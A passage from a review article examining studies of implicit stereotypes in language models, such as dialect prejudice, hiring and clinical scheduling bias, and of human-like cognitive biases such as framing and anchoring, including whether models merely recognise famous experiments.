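If a model has merely learned that a stereotype exists, it should be able to set it aside when giving advice. The second measure, the LLM Relative Decision Test, examines this. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on home and which a workshop on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias in either direction. Bai and colleagues asked who *should* take each role so that the model would be less likely to just describe the world as it is.

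The models refused about 20% of these requests, but none of the word lists. When they answered, 65% of their decisions followed the stereotype. The table gives averages over the eight models for some of the 21 stereotypes.

| Stereotype | Word test (0 = no lean) | Decision test (0.5 = no lean) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", pleasantness | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Disability, pleasantness | 0.63 | 0.65 |
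| Age, pleasantness | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Gender, career and home | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender, science and humanities | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Black and White names (word test); African and English accents (hiring) | -0.03 | 0.72 |
| Asian and White names (word test); Asian and English accents (hiring) | -0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sexuality, pleasantness | -0.12 | 0.43 |

The hiring rows are the most worrying for anyone who uses such a model to screen applicants. The model wrote profiles of two people with different accents, and matched one to a job such as executive and the other to a job such as clerical worker. An earlier run with names instead of accents gave similar results. The word test had found nothing for the same groups, but Katô and Miyao's complaint about embedding studies applies here. The word test measured pleasantness and the hiring test measured status, and a model can associate a group with low-status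 jobs without associating it with unpleasant words.

To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, first the word list and then the decision. They fitted a logistic regression to 617 such pairs, in which *x* is the word score:

$$P(\text{biased decision}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.457 + 0.986x)}}$$

Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. GPT-4 made the biased choice about 61% of the time when its word score was 0 and about 81% when it was 1. Word scores predicted the decisions, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.35 between single word scores and decisions, and 0.65 between the averages for each stereotype. A measure based on OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.47.

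However, part of this link may come from the design, because text already in a conversation influences what a model writes next. A model that has just written "Ben" after "management" may recommend Ben for the management workshop partly because of that line. The supplement also gives GPT-4's scores from runs that kept the two tasks apart. Across the 21 stereotypes, the correlation between the word and decision scores in those runs is close to zero. Leaving out the four hiring tests, where the two measures don't match in content, raises the correlation only to about 0.2. This is a crude check on a small number of averages, but it suggests that the word test is a poor guide to which decisions will be biased.

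Asking the model to compare two people also affects the result. When GPT-4 gave a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time, it nearly always approved of Julia leading a workshop on careers (0.94, where 1 means always yes) and always approved of Ben. The gap was clearest for the workshop on home, where Julia scored 1.00 and Ben 0.69. In a forced comparison, even a faint preference can decide every case. If a model rates Ben at 51 for management and Julia at 50, and always picks the higher, its decisions look totally biased. The decision score, like the WEAT, measures how consistently a preference goes one way, not how strong it is. A weak but consistent preference is still a practical concern, because employers usually have to choose one applicant over another.

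The decision test answers the objection that sorting words has nothing to do with behaviour. It also weakens the distinction between knowing a stereotype and holding it. A model that recommends Ben for management has gone from "he is a man" to a definite judgement, and its only other evidence is profiles it made up. On Johnson's functional account, that step is a bias. The model may still be guessing what the experimenter wants, since the prompt still offers two names and two topics that match them. Bai and colleagues grant that the decisions mirror the word lists and may therefore be less informative about ordinary use.

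### Prejudice triggered by dialect

An experiment that never mentions a group gives the model far fewer clues that it is being tested for bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their characters. In the version for language models, the prompt quotes a tweet in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its translation into standard American English, followed by a phrase like "a person who says this tends to be". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

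They did this with 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, they used surveys dating back to 1933 in which Americans chose adjectives for ethnic groups. The adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than those in any of the surveys.

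When the prompts named African Americans, the answers were far more favourable, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all the top adjectives were positive. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that this difference may come from post-training, in which GPT-3.5 learned from human ratings. The table gives the average favourability of the top adjectives, from -2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt reveals | GPT-3, before human ratings | GPT-3.5, after human ratings |
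|---|---|---|
| The race, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | -1.15 | -1.03 |

Of the changes in the first two rows, only the first is significant. Post-training seems to have improved what the model wrote when a group was named, and to have changed nothing else. The innocent explanation, which the first of the five tests has to allow for, is that nobody had trained the model to treat the dialects equally. The bias is just as real for the people it affects, but this explanation weakens the parallel with someone like Frank, who sincerely believes in equality.

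The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Given only a statement by a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, more often than with jobs such as professor or economist.

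Hofmann and colleagues used texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors to test whether the models associate any non-standard writing with negative traits. A general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for the near future, were enough to evoke them, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. Dialect is a proxy for race in Johnson's sense, so the experiment can't show whether a model first infers that the speaker is Black.

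These results could still reflect the model's knowledge of other people's prejudice. When a model completes "a person who says this tends to be", it may be predicting what people on the internet would write, and when it gives a verdict, it may be predicting what a prejudiced jury would decide. But that wouldn't explain why the same model is so positive about African Americans when the prompt names them, unless post-training had taught it to stop making such predictions in that one case.

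### Naming the group and hinting at it

Naming a dialect in the prompt can increase bias, which would be unexpected if post-training mainly protected groups that a prompt names. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. Labelling a tweet as African American English made the ratings more biased. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a similar result for German by Bui and colleagues, who found stronger stereotypes when the prompt named a dialect than when it only gave examples.

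The two studies tested different conditions, although Kondapally and colleagues present this result as contrary to the earlier one. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect without assigning it to a group. Developers have had good reason to train models to be careful with the words "African American", but perhaps less reason to do so with the name of a dialect. In the newer study, the bias also grew when a model rated the two tweets side by side, which supports Bai and colleagues on relative judgements.

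*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state their identity with users who only sound like members of a group. The study asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who claimed to be a Black man than for one who claimed to be a White man. When the request was in African American English instead, the gap was 0.6 points. Qwen never failed to complete a sentence.

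Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training that reacts to particular words. This explanation is uncertain because only 38 of the 1,743 failures they counted were outright policy refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Tone also differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses to dialect were 0.006 more negative than responses to White users, while responses to a stated Black identity were 0.005 less negative. These differences are tiny, and the dialect requests were artificial ones that the researchers drafted with a language model's help. Still, like the earlier work, the results suggest that a model can respond differently to a stated identity and an implied one.

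Direct and indirect measures sometimes agree. Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, a Dutch street language with many words from migrant communities, such as *doekoe* for money. They gave 83 people an IAT and a direct rating task, and gave language models the word test and the same ratings. Both people and models linked Straattaal with a migration background on both kinds of measure. In the word test, the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The agreement between measures is expected if post-training causes the split seen elsewhere, because associating a dialect with migrants isn't in itself an insult that developers would train a model to avoid.

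### Two patients and one appointment

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) adapted the decision test to a clinical setting in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*. They studied seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly. But in the word test, which had eight categories with fifteen positive and fifteen negative words each, they tended to assign negative words to "transgender" and positive words to "cisgender" in both languages. This bias was most consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

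The models then acted as schedulers with one appointment and two patients, one transgender and one cisgender. When asked, all of them answered that both patients deserved equal treatment. Each model received 100 pairs of invented patients for each of eight services, with every pair shown in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first name. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients significantly more appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care.

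The models may have favoured cisgender women because they make up most of the people who need a gynaecologist. Hirsch and colleagues argue that group size shouldn't decide between two individuals, because a transgender man may have the same anatomy and the same need, and would get lower priority for no medical reason. When they gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the bias shrank but didn't vanish. This is better evidence than a choice between names alone, because the model had relevant information and the identities still affected the result. Requiring an explanation reduced the bias in gynaecology and prostate care for several models, but not in mental health.

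### A sorting task with a right answer

The study by Cohen and Kincaid is the closest to the original IAT and deals best with the problem of guessing. Each trial shows a word, such as "salary", and two paired labels. In one block the labels are "male and career" and "female and family", and in the other the pairs are swapped. The correct answer is always the label that contains the word's own category, so "salary" goes with career whichever sex is attached to it. A model therefore doesn't need the stereotype to answer correctly. If it makes more mistakes when the pairs are swapped, the association has interfered with applying a simple rule, much as it slows people down in the IAT.

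In the gender and career test, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower with the swapped pairs, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 trials. The plausible range is wide, from 2.6 to 17.3 points. In the gender and science test, its accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on career and almost nothing on science, and GPT-5's fell by less than half a point on each. Refusals don't explain the differences, because Cohen and Kincaid analysed them separately and all three models gave a valid answer more than 98% of the time.

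This result counts against the claim that all chat models carry such associations in a form that affects their answers, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 lacks them. Reasoning mode may have helped GPT-5, since Apsel and Jones found that reasoning lowers some scores on the word test. The task may also be too easy to reveal a weaker effect, since Cohen and Kincaid scored only which label the model chose and had no finer measure, such as reaction time.

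## Do models show framing effects and other errors of judgement?

A model that sorts words by a stereotype may only be giving the answer that the prompt suggests. Tests for cognitive biases can avoid this more easily, because researchers can put the two versions of a question in separate conversations, with one describing lives saved and the other lives lost. The model then can't tell from either prompt what the researchers are comparing, unless it recognises a famous problem.

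### Scoring a bias with two prompts

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built tests of this kind for 30 biases. Each test has a control prompt and a treatment prompt, which differ only in an element that should trigger the bias. One of the simplest tests is for anchoring, the pull that an initial number exerts on a later estimate. In the control prompt, the model plays a marketing manager and sets the budget for promoting a new phone service on social media, choosing a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87 came from a number generator, so it has no bearing on what the budget should be.

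In its most common form, the score for a test is:

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

Here *a*₁ is the answer to the control prompt and *a*₂ the answer to the treatment prompt. The sign *k* is set to 1 or -1 so that a positive score means a bias in the same direction as in people. If a model allocates 50% under the control prompt and 70% under a treatment prompt that mentions 87%, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. A longer version of the formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference value instead of from zero.

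Dividing by the larger answer keeps every score between -1 and 1, but shifts of the same size can get different scores. A move from 20% to 40% is also 20 points, but it scores 0.50. Malberg and colleagues also didn't give the tests to people, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.4 is stronger or weaker than the human bias. The average scores are more reliable for the direction of a bias than for its size, because a program that answered at random scored about zero.

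### Thirty biases in twenty models

For variety, Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 tests. They ran these on 20 models available in 2024, all now several generations old. The models could reason freely before choosing, so the scores don't come from snap answers. The table shows six of the biases with higher average scores.

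| Bias | What it is | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Wanting more information even when it can't change the decision | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Anchoring | Estimating too close to a number seen first | 0.39 | -0.05 | 0.67 |
| Halo effect | Letting one good quality colour the judgement of others | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than equal gains | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
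| Hindsight bias | Seeing an outcome as more predictable once it is known | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Bandwagon effect | Choosing what many others choose | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The framing effect averaged 0.41. Most of the other biases were also positive on average, but two were strongly reversed: status-quo bias, which is people's tendency to stick with the current arrangement, and the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The models leaned towards change in both tests.

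An average also hides large differences between models. On in-group bias, favouring members of one's own group, GPT-4o scored 0.00 and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.63. GPT-4o also scored 0.00 on confirmation bias, but its anchoring score of 0.60 was among the higher ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model absorbs human-like biases from its training text as a single package. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability.

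A newer set of tests relied less on machine-written material. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 versions of each scenario, wrote every version at five levels of detail, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with the bias being tested.

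These percentages count biased answers without subtracting those the model would also give in a control condition, so some of those answers may have other causes. One illustration involves an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes. Identifying the person in dress clothes as the therapist counts as biased, but clothes are real evidence about someone's job. The framing illustration is a better test because it has a right answer. A surgeon with an 11% mortality rate is a better choice than one with an 83% success rate.

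The models gave more biased answers on tests of representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype) and of avoiding gambles that might lose money than on the other tests. Confirmation bias was rare in several models. It appeared in about 1% of answers from two of Microsoft's Phi models, Phi-3.5-mini and phi-4, which is consistent with GPT-4o's score of zero in the earlier battery. Framing biased about 74% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers but about 18% of phi-4's.

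Adding detail to the prompt reduced most biases, by up to 14.9% for availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. But it increased overattribution, or blaming a person's character for what the situation explains, by up to 8.8%. Knipper and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be less biased, so the two batteries give conflicting results on model size. They share too few models and methods to tell which is right.

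### Rewording a gamble

Test batteries cover many biases, but several experiments have studied the framing effect alone. In one of the earliest, Binz and Schulz (2023) found the effect in GPT-3 using classic problems from psychology. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested newer models on four stories, which concern an outbreak, a threat to a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each story offers a safe option and a gamble, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem does.

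Each story had a gain version, worded in terms of what is kept, and a mirrored loss version, worded in terms of what is lost. Before choosing, a model could also request up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, covering topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option in the gain version than in the loss version.

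| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people do. The cards usually shrank the gap, but this doesn't show that information makes models less susceptible to framing. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so they gave a model that gambled under loss wording several reasons not to. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, which exposes the model to both wordings at once. The prompt also changed between the first two columns, because a model with no cards answered in one step.

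The results also depended on the exact wording. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths, the version closest to the published disease problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the stories without changing the facts, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test that used only one wording of one story could have made the same model look strongly or barely biased.

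They also gave the original four stories to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When the students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear gap. However, the students always saw the outbreak and fund stories first and worded as gains, and they chose how many cards to open. They were opening fewer by the later stories, which were worded as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore decline to compare the students' 19-point gap with the models' gaps.

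### The same odds in two wordings

People who ask a model for advice often ask whether to do something that might not work, but rarely ask it to choose between a certainty and a gamble. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions of the first kind about health, money, careers and legal disputes. One version of a question might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

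The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". These two made up 92% of the changes, so when the answers differed, the models were almost always more cautious with the prompt that mentioned failure. The wording mattered more when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings for the action by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%.

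Some of these changes could be noise, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to an identical prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to the two wordings. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between the wordings fell to 6.7%, about the level of the noise. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability and base their advice on it reduced disagreement only to 22.8%.

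The direction of the effect is human-like here too, although it seems at first to contradict the card experiment. Loss wording made models gamble more in the wildfire and reserve fund scenarios, but made them advise against taking a chance on a treatment or an investment. People also gamble more under loss wording in the disease problem, and they judge a treatment less favourably when they are told its death rate instead of its survival rate. Simple caution in response to negative words would explain the models' advice but not their increased gambling.

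### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the largest study by number of models, used a different kind of rewording. It asked 82 models to imagine being a person who must vote for option A or B. One prompt emphasises personal survival: every living human must choose, anyone who picks A will survive, and anyone who picks B will die if less than 50% of people pick B. The other emphasises the group: if more than 50% pick A, those who picked B die, and if more than 50% pick B, "everyone will survive".

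Each model answered each prompt 20 times. With the personal wording, 4.3% of answers were B. With the group wording, 68.8% were.

Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, which is nearly right:

| Vote | Share voting B | Personal wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 50% | Survives | Survives (implied) |
| A | Over 50% | Survives | Survives |
| B | Under 50% | Dies | Dies |
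| B | Over 50% | Survives (implied) | Survives |
| Either | Exactly 50% | Survives (implied for B) | Not stated |

The two wordings differ in outcome only if there is an exact tie, which hardly matters in a vote by billions of people. But readers of the personal wording have to work out that a majority for B saves everybody, and readers of the group wording have to work out that A is always safe. The change in votes may therefore partly reflect models that didn't work out the missing fact.

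Changing votes between the two wordings is also less clearly an error than switching answers in the disease problem, where the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else decides. Voting B helps only if enough others do the same. If everyone reads the group wording, a voter might reasonably expect more people to choose B, which makes B safer and more useful. A careful person who wanted to save lives could therefore rationally answer the two prompts differently. Wang and Zhang didn't test people, so nobody knows how much their answers would change.

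Models also varied widely on this task. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%, a change within chance. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect. Without visible reasoning, 81.1% of answers were B under the group wording and 5.4% under the personal wording, a gap of about 76 points. With visible reasoning, the figures were 25.4% and 0.3%, a gap of about 25 points. This comparison was exploratory, and some of the difference may come from which models had reasoning turned on.

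### Leading questions and added clauses

Some benchmarks use "framing" for changes that go beyond rewording. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models in *Framing QA* on questions that name a possible answer. In one example, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model might have to judge whether "this is a courts question" (it is), answer "this is not a courts question, correct?", or say whether it is a consumer question, given how unhappy the customer is with the shop. The right answers don't change, because the facts are the same each time.

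Kim and colleagues report that even models with good average accuracy could have almost no cases in which they answered every version correctly. That is a useful warning to users, but such a strict score exaggerates the role of framing. Each legal, medical or financial case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions. If a model got 95% of them right and its mistakes were random, it would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. A fairer test of framing is whether accuracy is lower when the question names a wrong answer than when it is neutral. The benchmark includes neutral questions for its multiple-choice items.

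Unlike the larger batteries, *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) tested people and models on the same items. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. GPT-4 extended each sentence with a clause expressing the opposite sentiment. For example, a reviewer who won't waste money on a product again now also calls the experience a valuable lesson about wise financial choices. Five people and eleven models judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

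In WildFrame, every model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.52 or more, with the GPT models matching people least. Adding a positive clause to a complaint changed people's verdicts more often than adding a negative clause to praise, and the same was true of every model except GPT-4o. But the added clauses contain new information, so changing one's verdict after reading them isn't a mistake. WildFrame shows that models weigh mixed feelings in a sentence much as people do, but its method can't show whether they share people's inconsistency about equivalent facts.

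### Direction, size and the reasoning models

The direction of models' errors matches people's well for framing and anchoring, poorly for status-quo bias and the disposition effect, and inconsistently for much of the rest. The size of the errors is harder to judge. In the original disease problem, the gap between the two framings was 50 percentage points in people. Without cards, four of Chandramouli and Gernand's six models had larger gaps and two had smaller ones.

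Those percentages measure slightly different things, however. The human figure comes from hundreds of different people, many of whom would presumably make the same choice under either wording. The model's figure comes from running one system repeatedly, which is more like asking a single person the same question many times and wiping their memory each time. The model's 79-point gap therefore shows that wording strongly affects one system's choices, not that the model resembles a population more biased than ours.

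Models that reason before answering depart most clearly from the human pattern. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, presenting each pair once as gains and once as losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble averages 4,000, so someone who only maximises the average payoff would gamble when the amounts are gains and accept the certain 3,500 when they are losses. Prospect theory predicts that people will take the certain gain and gamble to avoid the certain loss.

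The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) closely matched those of the payoff maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For leading models that answer directly, the correlation was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. But these models didn't choose much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model's choices and people's was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. When an open model came in two versions, one trained for mathematical reasoning and one not, the two versions fell into different groups.

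The experiment by Ge and colleagues supports something narrower than their claim that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss wording, which Chandramouli and Gernand cite. It compares winning 5,000 with losing 5,000, which are different outcomes rather than one outcome worded two ways. Their consistency score also compares how often someone picks an option when winning with how often they reject it when losing. A person who takes the sure 3,500 and then gambles on the loss gets a perfect score, as does the payoff maximiser. So their finding that people were less sensitive to framing than the models that answer directly can't mean that people showed less of the classic effect.

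The correlations do show that reasoning models calculate when a calculation can decide the answer. In the disease problem, the two options are equal on average, so a model that works this out still needs another basis for choosing. Arithmetic can't settle most of Zhang and colleagues' questions either, because the prompt doesn't specify how much the user would value success or regret failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which behaved like a payoff maximiser with the gambles, changed its advice with the wording in 32.6% of their cases, though in only 14.1% of the smaller conversational set. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4%.

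Newer models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were less affected than GPT-4o-mini, which changed its advice in 63.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were at about 23%, but GPT-5 was slightly worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, at 29.2%. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that human-like intuitive mistakes on trick questions grew more common as models got larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. Models can learn to find the right answers to trick questions, but a request for advice under uncertainty often has no right answer, and its wording still affects what models recommend.

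## Do models have these biases or recognise famous experiments?

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem has appeared in textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts for more than forty years, usually with the results and an explanation. Psychologists often hide an experiment's purpose from participants, but they can't easily hide it from a system trained on their publications.

This contamination makes human-like answers hard to interpret. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, participants said which of three lines matched a reference line after several others, secretly working for Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 37% of the time. A model that does the same may be giving way to the group somewhat as people do, it may have recognised the experiment and be playing a participant, or it may be recalling the published figures.

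### Recognising an experiment

One check is to show a model the instructions for an experiment and ask what the experiment is about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, reports this check on 576 simulations in which language models stood in for groups of people. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games and about 43% for studies of cognitive bias in social settings. Older models had identified the purpose 50.8% of the time in a pilot, but the pilot covered a much smaller set of papers.

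A model can recognise an experiment without remembering its numerical results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) showed o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash the instructions for a laboratory market in which people's forecasts drive prices into bubbles. All four named the original paper and its authors, and in at least some attempts they described its main findings. But none of them knew how high the bubbles had gone. The price peaked near 1,000, and the models generally guessed between 100 and 300. They therefore knew enough to play a participant but couldn't have reproduced the data from memory.

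Models also don't seem to match people better on the experiments they recognise. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, asked models for the titles of the papers behind 175 experiments, mostly on everyday reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 29 exact titles, or about 17%. Its answers weren't significantly closer to people's on the experiments where its guess was closer to the right title (a correlation of 0.11). But a model could know a finding well without being able to recall the paper's title, and few of these experiments are as famous as Asch's.

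Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, are more pessimistic. They were responding to a study in which randomly paired model agents chose symbols and earned points for matching, until the whole population settled on one symbol. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. The agents' choices would therefore look the same whether they were behaving as people do or reproducing what they had learned about such games.

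*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses its knowledge of the game. In the team's experiments, a small, stubborn minority of agents could overturn an established convention, whereas agents following the textbook advice should have stuck with it. The reply does accept the criticism for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. In informal tests in 2024, most models gave the published research as the basis for their choices. That is weak evidence, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

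Disguising an experiment gives better evidence. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a disguised experiment on social balance, a theory about which patterns of friendship and enmity are stable (two friends with a common enemy, for instance). When the prompt listed who liked whom, groups of three agents formed balanced patterns 60.7% of the time, and the agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, they formed balanced patterns 34.4% of the time. The disguised version was also a harder task, so recognition may not explain the whole drop.

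Contamination can also make a model look less biased than it is, since papers about errors of reasoning usually explain the right answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of now-old models on sixteen mostly classic questions. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On six questions about preferences, later models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made preferences more human, and that more data and computing power made beliefs more accurate. But a model that had simply absorbed the literature might show the same split, because a paper on probability errors states the correct probability, while a paper on preferences mostly reports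 what people chose.

### New wording and unpublished results

If a model depends on familiar wording, changing the wording should change its answers. In the famous Linda problem, people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) describes changing "Linda" to "Bob" in a worked example shown before similar problems. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 123 problems then changed from right to wrong or the reverse, 110 of them in the same direction. GPT-4o showed no reliable change in the same test, but it did when the example included step-by-step reasoning.

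Writing completely new problems is a stricter check, but researchers seldom do it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a count of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios. That study was an early version of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared its answers across conditions with those of 119,330 real participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended, but GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

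A model can give the answers expected of a human participant even when the experiment wasn't in its training data, so a human-like answer to new content doesn't show that the model has the bias.

### Naming the experiment and replacing its content

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, runs each classic experiment in four versions in a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. The versions separately vary whether the prompt names the experiment and whether it uses the original material. When the experiment is unnamed, the task looks like a routine exercise. The versions with invented material keep the experiment's structure but replace its content. For example, they use strings of symbols in place of Asch's lines and a fictional logistics failure in place of the disease.

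The benchmark contains 41,904 trials across seven experiments, five of which worked as intended. Some runs gave the model a one-sentence personality. The table shows results from the runs without one for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Experiment and measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow the group | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
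| Anchoring: 0 = ignores the anchor, 1 = repeats it | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: gap in choosing the certain option | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minimal groups: share of refusals | n/a | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

**Conformity** appeared in gpt-oss-120B only when the prompt named the experiment. The model then went along with the group in 83.3% of textbook trials, more than twice the human rate, and its written answers gave the correct length before switching to the group's answer. That looks much more like playing a role than misjudging a line or recalling a statistic. The model could also simply be obeying the prompt, since telling it that it is in a conformity experiment comes close to telling it to conform. Bose proposes using the wrong name to test whether the model follows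 the label or the task, but hasn't yet run that test.

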